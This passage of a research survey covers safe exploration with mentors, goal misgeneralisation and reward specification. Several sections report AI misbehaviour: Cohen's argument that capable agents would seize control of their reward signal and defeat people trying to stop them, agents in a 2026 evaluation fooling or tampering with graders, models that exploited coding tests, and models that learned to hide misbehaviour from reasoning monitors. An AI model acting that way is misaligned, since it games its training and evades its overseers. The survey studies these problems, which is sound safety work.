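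A less contrived prior can have the same effect. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent with one action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and another that gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent gives a 50% chance to the date never coming. Trying the second action is worthwhile early on. With a discount factor of 0.9, a single try at the first step raises expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries at step 100 and gets nothing, its estimate of the chance that the date will ever come falls to 1 in 103, and another try is worth at most 0.455, so it never tries again. If the date was step 101, the principal loses half the available reward at every step from then on, even though each of the agent's decisions was reasonable.

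One fix is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent occasionally draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were the real one. This makes the agent optimal in the limit, at least on average over time. However, Cohen and colleagues prove that any agent that is optimal in the limit in all computable environments must give up its own safety.

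Their argument starts from something that the agent has tried only a few times, such as driving off a particular bridge. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which one more attempt brings maximal reward for ever. An agent that stopped trying would miss that reward and so fail to be optimal in that environment. It therefore has to keep trying, and the same holds for every computable course of action in every recognisable situation that keeps coming up. If each attempt has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, then

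$$P(\text{survives } n \text{ attempts}) \le (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, this is 37% after a hundred attempts and 0.004% after a thousand.

For a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. So the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues regard as incapacitation for an agent in the real world. The theorem assumes that the agent never finds a way to get near-maximal reward forever. The known asymptotically optimal agents, including the one that uses Thompson sampling, get destroyed or incapacitated even without this assumption. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent also gets destroyed if the danger remains accessible at a steady frequency.

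The theorem doesn't establish when the disaster will happen, and it covers only agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. Still, it shows how little safety asymptotic optimality provides. The standard is so lenient that an agent stuck in a trap meets it, yet pursuing it drives the agent into the trap. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, so he could never be asymptotically optimal. They consider AIXI's tendency to stop exploring quite sensible by comparison.

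### Asking for help

If someone who knows which door is good stands next to the agent, the agent can solve the problem by asking one question. Deciding when to ask is difficult, because an agent that always asks is useless and one that stops asking too early may not know about the next trap.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. Instead, it sometimes lets a mentor act, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from watching. The probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero. In a simple simulated environment with traps, Mentee outperformed both its weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. But its performance guarantee compares it with the mentor starting from the agent's current situation, so losses from earlier mistakes don't count.

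Kosoy's version counts regret from the first step and compares the agent with the optimal policy. It works in worlds with finitely many states and actions, and it assumes that one of $N$ hypotheses is true. Each hypothesis describes both how the world responds to actions and how the mentor behaves. The mentor must satisfy two conditions in every state:

- The mentor never takes an action that destroys value in the long run.
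- The mentor takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability above some $\epsilon$.

The second condition is undemanding. A mentor who picks the best action one time in ten and otherwise wastes time harmlessly would do.

The agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and follows that hypothesis's best policy for a fixed period. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor would never take that action in that state under any of the other hypotheses it still takes seriously. If there is such a hypothesis, the agent lets the mentor act, observes what the mentor does, and updates its beliefs. The mentor never enters a trap, so an action that the mentor might take under every remaining hypothesis must be safe, as long as the true hypothesis is among them.

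Suppose the agent at the two doors samples the hypothesis that the left door is good. Under the other hypothesis, the mentor would never go left, so the agent hands control to the mentor. The mentor goes left, which rules out the other hypothesis, so the agent doesn't need to ask again.

Each handover must teach the agent a minimum amount, and it began with only $\ln N$ units of uncertainty, so handovers become rare. The agent also drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. Otherwise a very unlikely danger could keep it asking indefinitely. By bad luck it may drop the true hypothesis and then fall into a trap, and the regret bound includes this risk. On a scale from 0 to 1, Kosoy proves that regret stays below

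$$C\left(N^6 \ln N\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon} + A\right)(\bar{t}+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

where $A$ is the number of actions, $\bar{t}$ measures the cost of a recoverable mistake, and $C$ is a constant. The bound shrinks to zero as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, meaning that the principal cares about an ever longer future. The number of handovers grows only as the fourth root of the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$.

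The bound shrinks slowly, though, and halving it takes a horizon 16 times as long. With ten hypotheses, five actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\bar{t} = 1$ and the unspecified constant set to 1, the bound reaches 0.1 only at a horizon of about 700 billion steps. The designer also has to fix the horizon in advance, because the algorithm's settings depend on it. Kosoy does show that an agent can reach the principal's full optimum despite traps, if it has some safe help and a short list of hypotheses that contains the truth.

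### When no situation repeats

A self-driving car never sees exactly the same road scene twice, so it can't collect advice state by state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, allow infinitely many states and give the agent no prior knowledge of how its actions affect the world. In return, they assume that advice carries over between similar states. Let $\mu_t(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in state $s$, and $\pi^m(s)$ the mentor's action there. Then for some number $\lambda$ and any two states $s$ and $s'$,

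$$\left|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\right| \le \lambda\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

So if the mentor braked before one icy bend, braking before a very similar bend is nearly as safe as whatever the mentor would do there.

The agent uses an ordinary prediction algorithm to guess the mentor's action, and checks its guesses by occasionally asking the mentor at random times. When it reaches a new state, the agent looks at earlier states where it asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar. If the mentor took the agent's intended action in one of those states, and that state is within a set distance of the new one, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it asks for help and does what the mentor does.

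Plaut and colleagues first prove that this agent avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor. The extra damage, added up over all $T$ steps, tends to zero as $T$ grows. From that they derive low regret. The agent never sees $\mu_t$, so the safety bound has to hold for every $\mu_t$ that satisfies the assumption, including ones that track the chance of moving into any particular group of states. An agent that is safe under all of them has to visit nearly the same states as the mentor, with nearly the same probabilities. Its total reward then can't be much lower:

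$$\text{regret} \le (T+1) \times \text{extra damage}$$

Regret here compares the agent's reward with the mentor's on separate runs from the same start, so an agent that takes the wrong door when the mentor takes the right one accumulates regret for the rest of the run.

Ignoring logarithmic and constant factors, both the regret and the number of questions grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions that describe a state. This is sublinear for every $n$, so the agent becomes self-sufficient. With one dimension, the formula allows questions on about 3% of the first million steps. With ten dimensions, it allows 53%, and the share falls to 10% only after $10^{22}$ steps. A camera image has far more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when $n$ is large, and suggest that initial data could make many of the questions unnecessary.

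Their agent also needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are. In practice this amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations without error, which nobody yet knows how to do. The agent must also know in advance a reasonably simple class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the algorithm takes a lot of computation to run. The agent never observes rewards, so it can't learn from them, and the theorem gives the principal no reason to expect more than her mentor already achieves.

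### Golden handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) return to an agent that weighs all computable environments, where states may never recur and have no measure of distance between them. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows rewards as low as $-L$, a large number chosen by the designer. After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent expects familiar behaviour to keep earning similar ones. Trying something new could improve on them only slightly and, as far as the agent knows, could bring a reward as low as $-L$.

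The trick resembles the dogmatic prior, this time put to good use. For any simple event that has never happened, the prior includes an environment that matches all past experience and then pays $-L$ for ever once the event occurs. If that environment has probability $q$, then after the event the agent's expected value is at most

$$1 - (L+1)\,q$$

With $L = 1000$, a probability of 0.2% is enough to bring this down to $-1$.

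That figure is the threshold for the handover rule. Whenever the best value the agent can find is $-1$ or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. At each step $t$, a mentor may also take over with probability $t^{-1/3}$, for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps, so that the agent can learn what results the mentors' methods produce. At all other times the agent maximises expected reward.

The expected number of steps that trigger the safety rule is finite over the agent's lifetime. The random handovers to a mentor also become rarer, but slowly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, they still put a mentor in control about 70% of the time around step one million and 26% around step one billion.

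The first of Ebtekar and Cohen's two results about this agent is sublinear regret against the best mentor, of order $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$ for any $\epsilon > 0$. More exactly, the agent's value falls short of the best mentor's by $\epsilon$ or more on fewer than about $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$ of the first $T$ steps, leaving aside mentors that it rarely consults. Like Mentee's, this comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent already in a trap could satisfy the bound.

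The protection against traps comes from the second result. Let $E$ be an event that a computer program can recognise, and $K(E)$ the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. If

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, the agent's own reward-seeking never brings about $E$ before a mentor has. The theorem covers any sufficiently simple disaster, and the designer doesn't have to list them in advance. It doesn't matter why the event is bad, so it also covers some cases in which the agent could score well by exploiting a flaw in its reward. But every extra bit in the description doubles the required $L$. An event that takes 20 bits to describe needs an $L$ of about a million times $2^C$, and a larger $L$ makes the agent hand over more often.

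The agent can't tell whether something new is good or bad. The rule that prevents disasters would therefore also block a cure for a disease if the cure were simple to describe but beyond any mentor's ability. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without these restrictions, and that a mentor might be unable to stop it. No computer can run the agent exactly as they define it, and they haven't yet tested an approximation.

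### Is a safe mentor a better assumption than a safe world?

Cohen and colleagues object that the usual assumption of reachability, that the agent can get from any state to any other, removes the problem of dangerous exploration instead of simplifying it. An algorithm designed for bell-shaped noise usually does only slightly worse when the noise has another shape, but an algorithm designed for a world without traps can fail completely if there is one, because it tries everything.

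The reachability assumption can be defended. The example of the two doors shows that theorists have to assume something, and Cohen and colleagues concede that their own results justify reachability in one sense. The assumption also holds for some tasks, such as learning a board game, where the agent can start again after every loss. Designers can make dangerous jobs repeatable in the same way by training the agent in a simulator, but only as far as the simulator is accurate. Kosoy doubts that a simulation can capture every relevant detail of a spacecraft or an operation, and Plaut and colleagues expect that sufficiently general agents will meet new situations after training however well their designers prepare them.

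A similar objection applies to relying on mentors. Kosoy's theorem assumes that the mentor is safe in every state, including states that the agent may reach but the mentor would have avoided. Ebtekar and Cohen's safety result does not rule out catastrophes that a mentor causes, and their mentors must handle situations that other policies have created. Plaut and colleagues don't require a safe mentor, but their agent then matches the mentor's rate of disasters as well as its rewards. They acknowledge that the problem of the two doors can also affect their work.

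Still, the assumption about mentors is easier to defend. Kosoy argues that for any task a person can do, somebody already has the knowledge needed to avoid the traps, so the problem is passing it on to the agent. The principal can also check a surgeon's record before letting him guide a surgical robot, whereas she can't inspect an unknown world for traps. The mentor doesn't have to understand the danger either. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may avoid a ruinous sequence of actions because it is strange and complicated, yet fail to recognise the danger if the agent proposed the same sequence. They therefore expect handing control to a mentor to be safer in many complex environments than letting the agent act while a person vetoes bad moves.

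This defence is weakest for jobs where a principal might most want an agent to surpass people. If nobody has run a certain kind of reactor, nobody has a record of running it safely. A cautious mentor can still refuse to start it, but then the agent learns nothing about how to run it and the principal gets none of its output.

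## Does training on the right reward produce an agent that pursues it?

The agents in the previous section pursue reward because their designers wrote that goal into the algorithm. Kosoy's agent, for example, computes the best policy for a hypothesis and then follows it. A neural network contains no such instruction. Its developers adjust its weights until its behaviour earns a lot of reward in training, and they find out only afterwards what that behaviour aims at.

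Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward for every parcel it brings to the delivery van, and the van always parks at door 3 during training. A robot that heads for the van and a robot that heads for door 3 earn the same reward. The reward is exactly what the principal wants, but the training data don't determine which robot she gets. She finds out when the van first parks at another door, such as door 5. Tabular Q-learning avoids this problem only because its convergence theorem assumes that the agent keeps visiting every state, including those with the van at door 5.

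### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't rely on a memorised route. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues then put it in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

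This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. A badly chosen reward causes a different problem, in which the agent scores well but the principal is dissatisfied. The CoinRun agent scores badly on the reward it was trained on.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one with no goal by comparing two explanations of its path, one that it pursues some goal from a given list and the other that it is a mere mechanism. In a small grid world, they tested a policy that walked competently to the goal's former location and calculated a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal. For a policy that broke down when its starting point moved, the probability was under 7%. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so for the video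 games they rely on observing the agent's behavior.

Their other experiments produced the same failure from different kinds of ambiguity. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. That is hard to call a mistake, since nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered. A third agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

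It is also hard to tell what goal an agent has learned, even after watching it fail. The CoinRun agent has two parts, an actor that picks the moves and a critic that predicts future reward. The critic predicted the most reward for positions next to the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, the actor went through it and kept going right. So one training run with a correct reward had produced two different substitutes for the coin, moving right in the actor and being next to the end wall in the critic.

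### How much variety does training need?

An obvious remedy is to vary the coin's position during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The maze agent was harder to correct, and kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

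Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a little variety in training may not be enough. A training situation is distinguishing if pursuing the substitute goal there reduces true reward, and $\alpha$ is the share of such situations in training. Rewards range from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the substitute goal everywhere loses at most 1 in each distinguishing situation and nothing in the others, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training that stops once a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum can therefore stop at this policy.

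Suppose the cheese is away from its corner in 1% of the training mazes, and training gets within 1% of the best possible score. An agent that always goes to the corner is then an acceptable result of training, but it may earn nothing in a building where the cheese is never in the corner. The theorem shows only that training could return such a policy, and whether it does depends on which policies the learning method favours.

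Their proposed alternative trains the agent for its worst case. Let $\theta$ stand for a situation and $V(\pi;\theta)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ there. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy that achieves

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta}\ \left[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)\right]$$

An adversary picks the situations where the agent falls furthest short of what was possible, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary will move the cheese away from the corner. An adversary that looked only for low scores would be less useful, because it could fill the training with unsolvable mazes.

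If the agent can see which situation it is in, some policy has zero regret in every situation. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in any mixture of situations it later meets. Developers don't have to guess the substitute goal in advance, but they need a simulator that can produce the situations where pursuing it leads to high regret, and a reward that is still correct in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards often go wrong in such rare cases.

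The researchers tested both kinds of training in three grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels, $\alpha$, from 0.001% to 10%. In two of the worlds, ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels produced goal misgeneralisation until $\alpha$ reached about 10%. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the substitute goal was the dish, about 1% was enough to prevent it. In the maze with the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods still worked at 1%. The most flexible of these methods, which could also edit levels, worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, provided the researchers computed the best achievable score exactly.

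That proviso matters because a developer usually has to estimate the best achievable score from the agent's own attempts. In the world of keys and chests, the agent rarely happened to get a high score in levels with few chests, so its estimated regret there was small and the adversary did not select those levels. With this estimate, the editing method did worse there than ordinary training. If distinguishing levels never occurred in the starting mix, the method helped only when its edits could create them.

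*CoinRun* (2023) reports correct generalisation by an agent that first trains with the coin at the right-hand end of the level, then continues to learn in the new levels without any reward information. The game has two obvious candidates for the goal, the coin and the end of the level. In a warehouse with hundreds of regularities, an agent that gets no further reward would have many more candidates to choose between, and only the principal could tell it which one she meant.

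### Why the simpler policy can win

The theorem about ordinary training does not determine which policy the learner will prefer. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) answer this for an idealised learner in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that describes how Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks trades accuracy against complexity.

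The idealised learner keeps a probability distribution over all settings of the network's weights. After $n$ trajectories, or complete attempts at the task, a setting's probability is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{-nG_n}$, where $G_n$ is its estimated regret per attempt. So low regret counts for more as data accumulate. But the total probability of a kind of policy also depends on how many settings of the weights produce it. Elliott and colleagues prove that, for settings near a local minimum of the regret, the negative logarithm of that total is approximately

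$$F_n = nG_n + \lambda \log n$$

The learner favours the region with the lowest $F_n$. The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, measures complexity. It is lower when more nearby settings of the weights do almost as well.

Take a simple policy with regret $G_1$ and complexity $\lambda_1$, and a better but more complex one with $G_2 < G_1$ and $\lambda_2 > \lambda_1$. The learner prefers the simple policy as long as

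$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\lambda_2 - \lambda_1}{G_1 - G_2}$$

If the complexities differ by 200 and the regrets by 0.05, the better policy overtakes the simpler one after about 43,000 attempts. With a regret difference of 0.001, it takes about 3 million. If the two policies earn exactly the same in training, as with a coin that never moves, the right side is infinite and the simpler policy stays ahead however much data the learner collects.

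This is consistent with the result about distinguishing situations. The difference in regret is the share of such situations multiplied by the loss in each, so if they are ten times rarer, the required number of attempts rises from 43,000 to about 530,000.

Elliott and colleagues checked the prediction by training an agent to find cheese on an open 11 by 11 grid. In the run they describe most fully, the cheese was at a random cell in 60% of episodes and in the top left corner in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. After a long plateau it began to head for the top left, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way. It went straight to the cheese only after another plateau. At each change, regret dropped sharply and estimated complexity jumped. Across 25 agents trained with the same settings, the average complexity estimates for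 the three phases were 28, 126 and 329.

The agent went through phases centred on the corner even though the cheese was somewhere else in most episodes. If its developers had stopped training during the second phase, the agent would have been competent and still improving by any ordinary measure, but pursuing the wrong goal. However, with other settings, some agents skipped the second phase.

These results cast doubt on an assumption behind most alignment guarantees, that training ends close enough to the optimum for the agent to be safe. Elliott and colleagues argue that an unfinished agent can be a different kind of agent from the finished one, not just a rougher version of it, and that its simplicity can keep a better policy from emerging at the current amount of data. They suggest that acquiring resources could be such a simple policy, because one habit that helps in many environments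 may be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each.

Nobody knows how often this happens. Suppose a principal would tolerate a regret of 0.01. After a million attempts, a policy with more regret than that ranks above the optimal one under the formula only if it is simpler by more than about 720 units, which is over twice the whole range in the grid experiment. Nobody has comparable figures for the goals of a large model. The theorem also relies on conditions that deterministic environments satisfy but many random ones don't, and it describes the idealised learner. Elliott and colleagues say its exact relation to gradient descent, the method developers use, remains an open problem, though the experiment supports the analogy in one small world.

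### Could the reward itself become the goal?

In the examples so far, the substitute goal is something in the environment, such as a corner or a wall. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a very capable agent would instead make receiving the reward signal its goal.

In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen imagines a magic box whose screen shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and a program passes it to the agent as its reward. This is about as correct as a reward can be. Yet two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen: the reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera reads. The agent could test them by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It would then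 receive a reward of 1, which fits the second hypothesis and contradicts the first.

The conclusion that it would do this, and then protect the arrangement, requires several premises:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about an unknown environment, including hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans over the long term and understands when an experiment is worth its cost.
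3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis about the camera.
4. The experiment is cheap whichever hypothesis is true.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control over the signal.
6. People who try to stop it would fail, because it is more capable than they are.

The second, third and fourth premises require little, as an example shows. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step, and each step counts for 0.99 of the one before. If the camera hypothesis is true, the card raises the reward by 0.4 at every step from now on, which is worth 40 in total. If it is false, the agent wastes one step and loses at most 0.6. The experiment is therefore worth trying once the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above 1.5%. An agent that cared only about the next step would need more than 60%, which is why short-sighted agents are one of the remedies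 that Cohen and colleagues discuss. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes other remedies, including design principles under which tampering with the reward no longer serves the agent's goal.

The claim that the outcome would be catastrophic depends mostly on the last two premises, because a system that people could switch off would be only a nuisance. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen therefore applies the argument only to systems capable of taking over the world. He gives at most a 10% chance that at least one assumption fails for every such agent built without deliberate precautions. This is a personal estimate that he meant to be generous to optimists.

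The researcher Alex Turner argues in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward in deep reinforcement learning is a tool that shapes the agent, and he rejects the assumption that the agent seeks reward. If developers reward a robot for putting trash away, each reward strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising trash and carrying it to the bin. The robot becomes disposed to put trash away, but the reward number need not appear in its reasoning. Turner expects that trained agents won't come to value reward primarily and for its own sake.

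The policy gradient formula partly supports his account, since reward affects the agent only through the update. An agent that never holds a card in front of the camera gets no reward for doing so, so training doesn't strengthen that behavior. The CoinRun agent also fits his account, since it ended up neither seeking reward nor following its own critic's predictions of reward. But it didn't seek the coin either, which is what the principal wanted.

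Cohen answers that some tasks can't be done well without aiming at reward. A chess program can collect reward just by trying to win. But an agent that is given a series of unfamiliar video games, and plays each one 50 times, can do well only by working out what earns points in each game and then doing it, which amounts to pursuing reward deliberately. Cohen expects an agent that has learned this strategy to consider it in other settings too, and to discover that it works. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern also holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

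Much of the disagreement is about which kind of agent is meant. An agent that predicts the reward of each plan with a learned model and carries out the best one aims at reward by construction, and the camera problem is real for it. Turner's account is the better default for a network that has merely been shaped by training. Whether enough training on varied tasks would turn such a network into the first kind of agent is an empirical question. Cohen's video-game example makes that plausible, but he moves too quickly from an agent that looks for the source of points in a new game to one that tampers with its reward at work. Language models are an awkward case for both sides because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so they could already have a tendency to pursue reward that reinforcement learning then strengthens. In an OpenAI evaluation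 in the summer of 2026, agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grader, though that doesn't establish how they came to do so.

### What one stage of training does to another

Modern systems are trained in several stages, and what an agent learns in one can spread beyond it. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to exploit coding tests later behaved badly in unrelated safety tasks. The reward was flawed because it reinforced passing the tests by any means, but the damage spread beyond the tasks with the flawed reward. Correcting the reward doesn't always solve the problem. Brennan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which developers penalised misbehaviour that showed up in a model's written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the model learned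 to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

Brennan and colleagues model selection, in which developers copy the agents that succeed and discard the rest. Suppose the environment rewards completing a task in 80% of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20%, and that within each generation the same choice is rewarded for every agent. An agent that always completes the task succeeds 80% of the time, the best any individual can do. But a population of only such agents dies out the first time following the rule is rewarded instead. They prove that a population grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its members choose the task and 20% choose the rule, although members then succeed on average only $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time.

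So selection on a correct reward can favour agents that don't maximise their own expected reward. This result depends on all copies facing the same uncertainty and on failure meaning elimination. When Brennan and colleagues relax these conditions, the best division can change, so the result is a weak guide to the training of any particular system.

The model also implies that later training can undo an agent's learned compliance with a rule. For example, an agent might choose each action in proportion to how often it has seen that action rewarded, starting from one imaginary observation of each. After 98 cases in which people rewarded following the rule and never completing the task, it breaks the rule 1% of the time. If developers then train it where only task completion is rewarded, ten further cases raise the rate to 10%, and a total of 98 raise it to 50%. Brennan and colleagues show that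 more experience with people makes such a reversal proportionally slower, but that violations can appear long before the agent's usual behaviour changes. An agent with limited memory is even more vulnerable to this reversal.

They compare this with a prohibition that developers build in, which later experience can't weaken. Such a prohibition suits cases where a single violation would be ruinous and the designer is confident about the rule, but if the rule is wrong, experience can't correct it. Their experiments with small neural networks illustrate the effects of training targets and memory, but don't establish that the same mechanisms operate in deployed language models.

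## Can the principal's objectives be written down or inferred from behaviour?

Even if training works perfectly and the agent pursues exactly the reward its developers gave it, the principal benefits only if that reward ranks outcomes as she does. Developers can try to write such a reward down or infer it from her behaviour and feedback. Both approaches have limits that more care or data won't remove.

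### What a reward can express

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of rewards, where each reward is a single number the agent receives at each step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies the preferences for which this is true.

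They start with a principal who compares histories, which are records of everything the agent observed and did, as well as gambles between histories. Four of their conditions come from the standard economic theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
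- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still does when the same chance of getting C replaces part of each.
- Continuity: if she ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

If she meets these conditions, there is a utility function $u$ whose expected value ranks all gambles as she does. The designer can turn $u$ into a reward by giving the agent the change in $u$ after every step. But this reward may depend on the whole history, which makes it hard to compute and to learn from. Practical methods use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

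For that, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. If the same step $t$ comes before two different histories, it must scale the difference between them by a fixed factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. They prove that all five conditions hold exactly when some reward $r$ satisfies

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$. The discount can vary from step to step, so a theorem that fixes a single discount rate covers fewer principals than this.

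Some ordinary goals fail these conditions. A principal who can't compare justice with mercy violates completeness, since having no preference is different from being indifferent. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can't encode goals that allow such incomparable values. A limit on average harm violates independence. Suppose a firm wants its warehouse to deliver as many parcels as possible while breaking at most one a day on average. Plan A delivers 10 a day and breaks 1, and plan B delivers 12 and breaks 2, so the firm prefers A. If a coin toss decides each morning whether the warehouse opens, plan A averages 5 deliveries and 0.5 breakages a day, and plan B averages 6 and 1. Both plans now meet the limit, so the firm prefers B.

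Very simple tasks can also defeat a Markov reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give the example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Another of their examples has just two states, and a robot in two corridors shows how it works. The robot passes through corridor 1 and then corridor 2, and it should keep to the same side in both. Let $L_1$ and $R_1$ be the rewards for keeping left and right in corridor 1, and $L_2$ and $R_2$ those for corridor 2, already discounted. Both acceptable routes must beat both unacceptable ones, so

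$$(L_1 + L_2) + (R_1 + R_2) > (L_1 + R_2) + (R_1 + L_2)$$

The two sides contain the same four numbers, so no choice of rewards works.

Adding the robot's choice of side in corridor 1 to the state fixes this, because the goal was coherent and the state only lacked a memory of that choice. Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward for a task in a known finite environment, or shows that none exists. However, they prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer who doesn't know where the agent will work may be unable to write the right reward.

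Another option is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that this can capture any set of acceptable deterministic policies. However, Bowling and colleagues point out that the extra flexibility comes from giving up at least one of their conditions.

For most principals, these limits matter less than the difficulty of supplying the numbers. Few people could assign a number to the harm of a scuffed wall or a dropped fork, two examples Abel and colleagues take from earlier work. An appealing alternative is to have the agent infer these numbers from people's behaviour.

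### Different rewards, same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations. Even perfect demonstrations leave it uncertain, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. For example, take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Potential shaping replaces the reward $r$ with $r' = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$. Suppose $\Phi$ is 5 in the loading bay and 0 elsewhere, with $\gamma = 0.9$. A robot that enters the bay gets a bonus of 4.5. If it leaves on the next step, it gets a penalty of 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5, so the detour gains it nothing. Over a whole lifetime, the discounted bonuses and penalties cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every policy's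 value shifts by that same amount, so the best policy under $r$ is also the best under $r'$.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much uncertainty about the reward each kind of data leaves, even when the amount of data is infinite. For most kinds of data, this uncertainty is harmless if the agent uses the learned reward only to find an optimal policy in the environment where people produced the data. Every reward that fits the data then leads to policies that are optimal under the true reward.

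The main exception is a set of error-free comparisons. Suppose a principal always ranks A above B and B above C. That doesn't reveal whether she would take B over an even chance of A or C, and an agent whose actions have random results needs to know. Comparisons by someone who makes mistakes can be more informative. The usual model gives the probability that she picks attempt 1 over attempt 2 as

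$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(G_1 - G_2)}}$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the total rewards of the two attempts and $\beta$ measures how accurately she chooses. With $\beta = 1$, she picks an attempt that is one point better 73% of the time and one that is two points better 88% of the time. Her error rate therefore reveals how much better one attempt is, provided that her errors really do follow this formula.

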